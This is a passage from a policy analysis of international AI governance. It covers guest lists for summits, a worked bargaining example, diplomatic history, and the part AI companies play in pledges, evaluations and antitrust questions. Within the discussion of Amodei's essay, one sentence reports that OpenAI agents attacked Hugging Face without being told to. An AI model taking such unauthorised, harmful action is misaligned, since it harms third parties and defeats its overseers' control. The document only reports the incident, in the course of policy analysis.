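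On transparency, for example, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific group APEC relies on officials to authorise such decisions. Turbov thinks these approaches serve the same purpose, so governments could recognise each other's rules without making them identical. He argues that if one forum stalls, the others can continue. He also thinks the agreement is durable because the institutions reached it separately.

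That last point is doubtful. Turbov himself notes that the OECD's principles had become a common baseline by 2024, which suggests that some institutions borrowed from one another. Governments can also pursue most of the priorities on his list at home. Those that agree AI should be accountable may still reject limits on frontier models, the issue on which Washington and Beijing disagree most.

Critics of the present arrangement worry more about execution than principles. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* describes a growing number of declarations with no one clearly responsible for carrying them out, and testing methods too different for officials to compare the results. It proposes that national AI institutes work as a network. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) also proposes strengthening that network and linking it to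 the UN's scientific panel. Neither solution requires a single global authority. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already concluded that the search for one was fading, because AI raised too many different problems for one institution.

Having several forums can cause problems when they do the same job in different ways. It does no harm for WAICO to train officials while the safety institutes compare test results, but conflicting approaches to incident reporting could cause confusion. The OECD already has a classification for AI incidents, and the planned US-China channel and the reporting that Norway and Finland proposed would each need one too. If each group defines a serious incident differently, a government could receive three reports without realising they describe the same event, or receive none because the event fell just below every threshold. New York and California have already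 coordinated their definitions. Governments could do the same before they agree on anything else, and it would not matter much which forum they used.

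## Deciding which states to invite

The choice of forum largely determines which states are invited, but the host usually has some discretion. Each host in the AI summit series draws up its own guest list. Even the G20, which has a fixed membership, met in 2026 without South Africa and with Poland, a non-member. A poor choice of invitees can prevent the meeting from reaching agreement, or lead to an agreement signed by the wrong states.

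### Four tests for a guest list

An agreement needs the consent of the states that must carry it out, and those states vary by subject. Limits on training frontier models would need the United States and China, because they have most of the computing power. A common form for reporting AI incidents could begin with almost any group of governments willing to use it.

Some states can undercut an agreement even if it can be concluded without their signature. For example, a country that rents computing power to developers avoiding the rules may have no AI company of its own and may never have asked for a seat, so a host can easily overlook it. To avoid this, a host can work out how a company would evade the planned rule and invite the governments that could stop it.

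States that bear the risk have a different claim to a seat. Australia, for example, has had a direct interest in incident reports since the breach of its health portal. Such governments can describe harm that the developers' home governments haven't seen. Their support also makes an agreement easier to defend elsewhere, though they rarely have the power to make others accept it.

Finally, inviting one government may keep another away. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so an agreement that relied on controlling chips would need its cooperation. But China claims Taiwan as its territory and would refuse to attend a conference that seated Taiwan as a state. The Asia-Pacific group APEC avoided this problem in 1991 by calling its members "economies" and admitting Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei". That works for a discussion forum but is harder to copy in a treaty that has to bind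 states.

A host shouldn't assume that every state that threatens to stay away will do so. In August 2023, Global Times cited a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Japan had told Britain it would not support inviting China to its AI summit. Britain invited China, and Japan still attended.

### How one more guest can prevent agreement

Suppose governments A and B are negotiating over how much to tell each other about AI incidents. On their scale, 0 means reporting nothing and 10 means reporting every incident immediately and in full technical detail. A would accept anything from 3 to 7, and B anything from 5 to 9. A third government, C, wants to protect its developers' secrets and would accept no more than 4.

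| Who takes part | What each accepts | Where all of them overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3–7, 5–9 | 5–7 |
| A, B and C | 3–7, 5–9, 0–4 | Nowhere |
| A, B and C, with testing help for C | 3–7, 5–9, 0–6 | 5–6 |

Agreement is possible when no participant's minimum exceeds another's maximum. With C present, agreement is impossible because B's minimum is 5 and C's maximum is 4. If everyone else's limits stay the same, adding a participant can only narrow the range that everyone accepts or leave it unchanged.

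Adding a second subject can again widen the range of terms all three would accept. If A and B offer to help C test its own models, C might value the help enough to accept up to 6, and all three could then agree on 5 or 6.

Whether C is worth this trouble depends on how many incidents happen there. Suppose each country has 100 incidents a year, and a government reports another tenth of its incidents with each step up the scale. A and B would share 140 incidents at level 7, while all three countries would share 180 at level 6 and 150 at level 5. But if C had only 10 incidents a year, the three would share just 126 at level 6, fewer than the 140 A and B would share without C at level 7.

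The example leaves out that one government's limit may depend on whether another joins. A might accept up to level 7 if C joins but only up to 4 if C stays out, because A's companies fear a rival that reports nothing. A and B would then have no overlap without C either. And if B would pay for the help only in return for level 7, agreement with C would again be impossible.

The example also assumes that everybody knows the limits. Real governments hide their limits and have good reason to exaggerate them, so a host may exclude a state that would have compromised. The numbers also don't show whether C would report honestly after receiving the help.

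### Different guests for different subjects in Washington, 1921–22

At the Washington Naval Conference, the United States wanted to stop a battleship race with Britain and Japan, and to settle disputes over China and the Pacific that made the race more dangerous. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes limited the naval talks to the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. He added China, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal for the talks on China and the Pacific.

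The treaties also had different members. Five states signed the naval treaty, and all nine signed a treaty promising to respect China's independence and territory. Only the United States, Britain, Japan and France signed another about their Pacific islands.

The two lists kept Belgium and Portugal out of the battleship talks. But the five naval powers took part in both sets of talks, so they could still trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Japan had wanted a large-warship tonnage equal to 70 percent of America's. It accepted 60 percent, and the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. This concession served the same purpose for Japan as the testing help does for C. Hughes also had an advantage that few hosts have, because American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that Japan would accept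 60 percent.

One dispute, over the Chinese province of Shandong, fitted neither list. Japan had taken over German-held territory there during the First World War. China wanted the conference to discuss the dispute, while Japan would talk only to China. Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, arranged talks between the two countries alongside the conference, with American and British observers in the room. On 4 February 1922 Japan agreed to give the territory back.

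China gained less on tariffs. Foreign treaties limited its power to set them, and it left the Washington conference still without full control over them. Soviet Russia, which the United States did not recognise, received no invitation and protested that it would not accept decisions made without it.

However, a better choice of states to invite probably would not have saved the settlement. Japan had signed all three treaties, yet it invaded Manchuria in 1931 and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty.

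### China's invitation to Bletchley Park

Britain also ended up with two lists for its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, after weeks of argument over whether to invite China at all. According to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading countries in the field. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of the governing Conservative Party, thought engaging with China made Britain look weak.

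Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted that much of the criticism came from the prime minister's own party. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* reported that the former prime minister Liz Truss had asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation because she did not believe China would keep to anything the summit agreed. The AI minister, Jonathan Berry, replied that the summit would discuss only safety. City AM quoted him as saying that Britain would share technical advances only with its allies.

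Truss's objection would have been strong if Britain had been seeking an agreement that relied on China's word. It was much weaker against a declaration that mainly recognised risks, because the declaration contained few commitments for China to break. Berry's distinction between discussing safety and discussing the technology is sensible but hard to maintain. Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires people to understand how it works, so some safety discussions are also about the technology.

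China attended both days of the Bletchley summit. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, took part openly on the first day, when China, 27 other countries and the EU agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, Sunak chaired a smaller meeting for what Britain called "like-minded" governments. Wu's ministry said afterwards that he was there, but Britain did not list him as a participant and he did not appear in the group photograph.

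On the second day, a group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, but not China. It is unclear whether China refused or Britain never wanted it to join. The Chinese ministry would not explain, and Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that China's presence might not be appropriate in some sessions. Reuters also suggested that Wu was absent from the public events because he was junior to the other participants.

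In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that events had disproved both those who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never agree. He was right about the second group, because China signed. But the opponents had doubted whether China would comply, and its signature could not show whether it would.

South Korea and Britain kept the arrangement for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, they used the same invitation list and asked China only to the ministers' meeting. The ten countries and the EU that had backed joint testing at Bletchley signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to the network of AI safety institutes. The ministers discussed when a model's abilities should count as a severe risk. The AI Seoul Summit's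 *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the EU. China took part in the talks but did not sign, The Independent reported.

At the Paris summit in February 2025 the positions were reversed. China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused.

Inviting China to Bletchley was worthwhile because it led to the first text on AI risks that both Washington and Beijing accepted. The separate session without China had a lasting drawback. Its participants promised in 2023 to widen their cooperation on testing, but the network that grew out of that cooperation still doesn't include China. An open offer to join, with published conditions, would at least have shown whether China was willing.

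### The guest list for Miami

Britain's critics were arguing about whether to invite a country that an AI agreement needs. South Africa has no leading AI developer, and the United States left it out of the 2026 G20 for other reasons. Rubio complained that it had ignored American objections to consensus texts during its own presidency, and he attacked its domestic policies and its relations with Iran. The two governments had also quarrelled over the handover of the presidency. The Los Angeles Times' *As G-20 summit in South Africa ends, U.S. absence looms large* (2025) reports that the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and offered to send an embassy official to its close, but South Africa thought it an insult for its president to hand over to someone so junior.

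Rubio also said that South Africa was no longer among the 20 largest economies, while Poland now was. Notes from Poland's *US invites Poland to take its rightful place* (2025) confirms that Poland had reached twentieth place, with an economy of over $1 trillion. But size cannot be the main reason, because Argentina is also outside the top 20 and kept its seat, and the Netherlands, which had a larger economy than Poland, is only a guest.

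On 23 November, the Ethiopian news outlet Mereja found 19 states on the official list, including Poland, along with the EU and the African Union. Another 13 countries were guests, none of them African. Ukraine, a guest at earlier summits, was not invited this time, according to *САЩ не поканиха Украйна на Г-20* in the Bulgarian newspaper Sega.

The heads of the IMF, the World Bank and the UN are not invited either. A White House official said in The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026) that these bodies are not G20 members and that the United States had invited only the leaders of sovereign nations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the G20 had become "basically the G100". On 3 December a UN spokesman said the UN would attend if invited, Xinhua reported.

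The summit will be smaller than the last one, though not by as much as Bessent's remark suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 42 countries with delegations in Johannesburg, and the Miami list has 32. Leaving out the international bodies does little to make agreement easier, since they have no vote and cannot block a text, but it does remove people who could help carry out an agreement. Many governments want help to develop and use AI, and the World Bank would be an obvious source of funding.

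The United States cut the agenda as well as the guest list. Patrick reported that American negotiators wanted the leaders' declaration to focus on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". According to Mereja, the American calendar has five ministerial meetings, compared with 25 under South Africa. South Africa's absence does not by itself explain the loss of African priorities, because a government or body that attends can protect a subject only if it is willing to object. The African Union was present and supported the whole of the finance ministers' statement, while China withheld its support from four paragraphs.

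South Africa's exclusion drew criticism but had few consequences for the host. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, chair of the African Union Commission, said "we condemn that, we reject that". The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked Trump to invite South Africa and in the same speech thanked him for inviting Spain, the Netherlands and Poland, according to Anews' *Friedrich Merz calls on Trump to invite South Africa to G20 summit* (2026). Hammond notes in *US G20 diplomacy gears up amid global concerns* that France also objected. These governments still took part in the American meetings.

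South Africa chose to wait, and its presidential spokesman called the year a "commercial break" (Qazinform, *U.S. invites Poland to G20, excludes South Africa*). By October, its ambassador in Washington said the country had moved on and was talking to Britain, the next host (Daily Maverick, *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub*, 2026).

Poland's place is no more secure. The Los Angeles Times' *G-20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* (2026) reports that Russia opposed Polish membership at the October meeting, and that other members' objections had not changed the decision on South Africa. A host can evidently give a country a seat for a year, but permanent membership requires the other members' agreement.

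The Atlanta meeting also tested whether inviting an unwelcome state would keep others away. European ministers objected to the presence of Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and threatened to boycott the group photograph. Rubio cancelled the photograph, and the Europeans stayed for the talks. As expected, the meeting ended with only a chair's statement, but diplomats attributed this mainly to wars and tariffs.

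Invited delegates can still be refused visas. According to Hammond, Russia's G20 ambassador complained that refused visas and accreditations had kept his country from taking full part in the finance meetings. Hammond gave this as one reason the finance ministers' meeting in April ended without a joint statement. Whoever hosts AI talks should therefore settle visas for technical staff as well as ministers before announcing who is coming.

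South Africa's absence changed little for AI in 2026 because the Carolina Principles require so little of anyone. The precedent is more worrying, because a consensus rule protects only the members that take part. Anything the leaders adopt in Miami this December will have the consensus of only the members the United States chose to invite, and a future host could exclude a government because it expected that government to object.

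### Arguments over status in Paris and Vienna

States that agree on who should attend may still disagree about each participant's status. In October 1968, the United States and North Vietnam agreed to bring South Vietnam and the National Liberation Front, the communist movement fighting in the South, into their talks in Paris. They avoided the question of status by speaking of two sides, each free to choose its own members. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, feared that the Front would appear to be his government's equal and refused for several weeks to send a delegation.

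When the South Vietnamese delegation arrived in December, the dispute turned to the shape of the table. North Vietnam wanted one that showed four equal delegations, such as a square, while South Vietnam wanted two facing sides. On 16 January 1969 they agreed on a round table without flags or nameplates, with two small rectangular tables placed 45 centimetres from it at opposite points. This allowed North Vietnam to interpret the seating as four delegations at one table and South Vietnam to interpret it as two separate sides.

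The war was partly about whether the Front was a legitimate party in the South, so the quarrel had substance even though it looked absurd to people following the war. The table arrangement let the talks begin without settling that question. The real bargaining then moved to private meetings between Henry Kissinger and the North Vietnamese negotiator Le Duc Tho. They had a draft by October 1972, but Thieu, whose government had taken no part in writing it, rejected it.

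Even the signing in January 1973 required two versions of the agreement. All four parties signed one that did not name the Front's government, while the United States and North Vietnam signed another that did.

A similar question held up the preparatory talks on reducing forces in Central Europe, which opened in Vienna on 31 January 1973. NATO countries wanted any reductions to cover Hungary, where the Soviet Union had four divisions. Otherwise the Soviet Union could simply move troops there from Czechoslovakia. The Soviet government replied that if the reductions covered Hungary, they should also cover Italy.

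The two sides did not agree until 14 May that Hungary would be a "special participant". It could attend and speak, but would not be one of the 11 states that made the decisions and whose forces or territory the reductions would cover. The Western governments stated for the record that they might raise Hungary's status again. The talks lasted until 1989 and failed, chiefly because the two sides never agreed on how many troops the Eastern countries had. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces avoided the dispute over Hungary by covering Europe as far as the Urals.

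Hungary is the closer parallel for AI. A country that rents computing power to foreign developers might attend talks on training limits while insisting that the limits apply only to the developers' home states. The other states could start negotiating on those terms, but their agreement would have the same gap that NATO saw in Hungary.

### Observers, separate sessions and later accession

Hosts usually try to avoid choosing between inviting a difficult state and excluding it. One option is observer status, which lets the state listen, and often speak, without taking part in the decision. This suits an undecided government, but it fails when the agreement depends on the observer doing something, as NATO thought it did with Hungary. Hosts can also stop inviting an observer. Taiwan observed the World Health Organization's annual assembly from 2009 to 2016, but the invitations stopped after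 its relations with Beijing worsened.

A host that holds separate sessions can choose which states to invite to each according to its subject. The Washington conference of 1921 is the best example, and it worked largely because the main powers took part in both sets of talks. At the Bletchley summit, Britain did not treat China as a full participant in the testing session, so there was little chance to offer China help with testing in return for reporting more incidents. Separate sessions also make the excluded state suspicious of the talks it is left out of, and secrecy about who is attending makes this worse.

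A small group of states can finish a treaty text and then open it to others, as the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union did with the 1963 test ban. States that join later face terms they did not write. If existing members have to approve each newcomer, they can also demand concessions in return for admission. China applied to rejoin the world trade system in 1986 and needed 15 years of negotiations to get in.

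A group that expects to grow should write a first text that the next member can accept. In the worked example, if A and B settle on 7, the most that A will accept, C cannot join without reopening the agreement, because C will accept no more than 6, even with testing help. If A and B settle on 6 and publish their offer of help, they give up one step on the scale and C can sign when it is ready.

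## Deciding what part companies play

The National reported that executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon went to Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026 for the launch of AI principles that their industry had helped to write. A government preparing talks on frontier models can hardly leave such companies out, because they hold the models and most of the evidence about them, but it can choose what to ask of the companies. A company can do at least six jobs in a negotiation, and each gives it a different way to influence the result.

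### Six jobs for a company

A company engineer who joins a national delegation as an adviser can tell negotiators within minutes whether, for example, a 24-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents is workable. But an adviser often sees the delegation's instructions and learns where it is willing to compromise, which the employer would want to know. An adviser may also call a rule impossible when it is only expensive. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in the ozone talks of the 1980s, complained that company executives sat on European delegations and that European positions closely followed those of the producers.

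Companies also supply evidence without joining anyone's delegation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Without them, officials would have to rely on what outsiders can learn from a finished product. A company can slant this evidence without falsifying anything, by choosing which tests to run and which results to share.

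Companies can sign their own pledges, which no parliament has to ratify and which can cover firms whose home governments would never sign a treaty. But companies tend to promise what they already do, and can then cite the promise as a reason for governments not to legislate.

When companies help write an agenda, governments get subjects on which the companies are likely to cooperate. The danger is that the draft may leave out other subjects, such as who pays when a model causes damage abroad, and delegates rarely notice such omissions.

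Sponsors pay for halls, interpreters and poorer delegations' travel. In return they may get speaking slots and dinners with ministers. A host may also hesitate to criticise a firm that is paying for the event.

Finally, companies lobby at home. Their lobbying helps a government learn early what its legislature is likely to accept, but it can also end a proposal before any other country sees it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says that in August 2026 the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned President Trump and stopped a proposed self-regulatory body for AI, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs. This is one columnist's account, and he does not give his source.

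One person can play several of these roles. In 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang flew to Beijing with Trump, joined a commission set up by a UN agency, addressed the G20 meeting, attended a royal gathering on AI in Scotland and signed a White House accord on AI safety. According to the columnist, he also made one of the August calls. An official who hears from him in one of these settings should know about the others.

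### What companies promised in Seoul and Washington

The best test of company pledges so far is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Four more joined later. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China as well as the main American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, stating which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would test for them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds it had set.

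Many of them missed the deadline. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025. One of the 12, xAI, had issued only a draft. It promised a revised version within three months but published it after about six.

Even when companies published on time, people could dispute whether they had kept their promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its pledge because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published safety information about it only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Both positions were defensible, because the text called for openness about safety work but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The most important promise is even harder to check because each company chose its own thresholds. Two companies could release equally dangerous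 models, and only one might be breaking its promise.

The White House tried a different design in 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of checks. A company monitors its models, an internal team tests whether the monitoring works, an independent auditor reviews both, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

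This improves on Seoul because people outside the company look at the controls. But the accord has no legal force, and it focuses more on whether a company follows its own procedures than on whether they are strict enough. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which the government might later put into law. A company that signed a voluntary pledge in September may therefore be helping to write a law, and possibly an American negotiating position.

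Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign the Washington text. Microsoft signed the Paris declaration six weeks later, so the missing signature is poor evidence of what the company would accept elsewhere. A government that wants to know should ask Microsoft directly.

### From the lunch in Évian to Buckingham Palace

The working lunch with G7 leaders in Évian on 17 June 2026 was about the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI, as KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports. It included the heads of the three leading American labs and smaller developers from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain.

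At the lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition* attributes this to unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC. By the same account, Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excluded China. Canada's Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead.

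Anthropic had an immediate interest in the subject. Five days earlier it had taken its two newest models offline to comply with an American order barring foreign nationals from using them. An agreed system of access for allies would have served both the company's business and its views on safety, so it is unclear from the proposal which mattered more.

The executives had little visible effect on the outcome. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) found no binding results. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to American models, which resembles what Amodei wanted. But Reuters had reported the scheme the day before the lunch (The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*), so the idea cannot have originated there.

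Two weeks later, companies got permanent seats on a new body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Rwandan President Paul Kagame, Salesforce's Marc Benioff and the head of the International Telecommunication Union launched it on 2 July. It has about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues list heads of state or government from Estonia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Singapore, among others, alongside executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and Qualcomm.

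At its first meeting, the commission gave priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Many governments also want to connect them, and doing so would enlarge the market for several of the companies. This shared interest is not improper, but it makes the commission a doubtful place to prepare talks on limiting frontier models, because the companies' executives can help choose its subjects.

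France brought companies and governments together again on 9 November, mostly by video. Executives from seven companies took part, and ten companies signed the declaration. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists what each side promised. Developers will tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build ways to shut them down. Governments will provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. They will also clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, partly to give companies legal certainty.

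The exchange makes the Paris text more useful than a company pledge alone, because each side has something to lose if the other stops cooperating. The text also covers liability, which companies might have preferred to leave out. However, Libnanews (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said at the time that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. A common framework could end up very loose if it has to fit them all.

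The Buckingham Palace text, known as the Dumfries House Principles, is less demanding and does not propose a system of regulation. King Charles gathered industry leaders in September at Dumfries House, his Scottish property. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks on the wording, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Under the ten principles, AI should serve people and the environment, "prudence at the frontier is common sense", and people should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly, as Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports.

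The principles also state that developers and deployers should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said that engineers now had to make clear who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life. Assigning that accountability is the hard part, and the word "proportionate" leaves it undecided. Since the drafting was confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone proposed a firmer rule and a company objected. A government that borrows this wording for an official agenda should reopen the question.

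### What the developers want governments to negotiate

Anthropic has published the most detailed requests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would adopt compatible safety rules and defend one another against attacks that use AI. They would keep making membership more attractive until, ideally, every country joined.

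His September essay turned to the speed of development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own improvement and that safety work needed time to catch up. He also cited an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, although nobody had told them to. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
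- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step has four levels, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. Amodei thinks a pause is unlikely. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he also wants democracies to keep the largest possible lead over China so that they have room to slow down. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), asks the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. It also proposes five elements of a law, including audits and "speed limits" on AI that improves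 itself.

Those two requests to Washington are hard to combine. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary by Alberto, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude China from global governance. The New Indian Express makes a related objection using a model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, a leader and a laggard each decide whether to race based on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut.

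If the model is right, exchanging incident data with Beijing would do more to support an agreement than tighter chip controls. Amodei could reasonably answer that the controls are instead meant to make it less dangerous for the leader to slow down, whatever the laggard does. But a government cannot expect China to welcome that reasoning, so it would be wise to discuss incident data and chip controls in separate talks.

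The same column questions the proposed speed limit. Amodei takes SALT as his model, but SALT limited launchers, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks much like one where a model is answering users' questions. The evaluators in his first step might be able to tell the difference, which is a strong reason to negotiate their access before negotiating limits.

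OpenAI's request is broader and less specific. In Évian, Sam Altman called for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and help countries cooperate. The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition* takes this wording from OpenAI. Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* quotes Altman telling the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He said that citizens of "the free world" should make the rules, but did not make clear whether China would have a seat in the forum. In September he also backed the idea of pacing.

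Google DeepMind's requests, including one for an American-led standards body, are known mostly through Hassabis. The National reports that he stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair. A government should therefore ask Google to confirm anything it takes from his speeches.

Chinese developers are more likely to appear in texts organised by a state-linked institution. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance close to the government. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Foreign officials can learn much more from such texts about what Beijing is comfortable with than about where a Chinese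 company disagrees with it.

The American labs and the Chinese institute therefore come closest to agreement on shared testing methods. A first agenda could start with those methods without adopting any company's view of who should lead.

### The charge that firms write rules for themselves

Critics suspect that companies ask for regulation they can afford but their competitors cannot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when the company proposed slowing it down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would stifle new companies before they could grow.

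The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic proposal that partly answers this. Its rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would be exempt for a long time. But the thresholds do not help a company that is large enough to be covered but well behind the leaders. If all the covered companies have to slow down, their ranking may stay the same.

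A second charge is that the evaluators are not independent enough. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners work for the supervisor, while an AI company invites and contracts its own evaluators. The American Conservative reports that METR takes no money from AI companies but has received funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These arrangements don't prove that the evaluations are biased, but they make the evaluations weak evidence for a government that already distrusts the company, and Beijing would certainly raise this objection.

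Labs have also given evaluators less access than promised. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the work labs have allowed evaluators to do but finds that evaluators have not had fully employee-like access, partly because labs want to protect trade secrets.

The usual reply, that governments cannot assess frontier models alone, is largely true. Officials need the company's records to find out what an agent did during training, and the American scheme for seeing models before release is voluntary. Anthropic's disputes with Washington also suggest that it doesn't control its regulator. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in March 2026, according to The New Indian Express. But a company can be at odds with one department and still help another write a rule.

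Governments depend on companies for evidence, which is a good reason to require that evidence from them but a much weaker reason to let them choose the agenda. A doctor needs a patient's account of the symptoms but still decides which tests to order. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Countries that have no frontier developer have a further objection. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a system designed by rich countries is unlikely to win the cooperation it needs from other countries. If companies from those rich countries also draft it, other governments have even less reason to regard it as their own.

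### Why companies cannot simply agree among themselves

Competition law limits what developers may agree on before talks begin. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to produce less usually violate it. Good intentions are a poor defence against such a charge. An engineers' society argued that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids endangered the public, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978.

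American courts let competitors lobby the government together. In 1961, the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. AI companies can therefore probably write a joint letter asking governments to negotiate a limit on training. But if they privately agree to observe the limit while they wait for an answer, they take a serious legal risk.

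Amodei's September essay asked for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the request within hours.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. The case tests how far the protection for public advocacy goes. Calling for a law in an essay looks safe. If a rival replies that it agrees and will slow down too, that is closer to the kind of exchange the Sherman Act forbids, especially if both companies then slow down.

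Much useful cooperation carries less risk. The Mercatus Center, in a comment to American regulators, argued that the central question is whether collaboration is likely to harm consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. A shared test for biological risks does none of these by itself, though a shared ceiling on the speed of development could easily count as restricting output or suppressing innovation. This distinction fits Altman's view, also reported by the Associated Press, that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

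Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty discourages even legitimate cooperation, and that a coordinated pause raises this problem most sharply. It quotes a leading developer saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. If each company publishes such a condition independently, they may all stop without making an agreement, though a court might still infer one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper, adds that the labs worry about both domestic and global regulators. An American waiver would not bind the European Commission.

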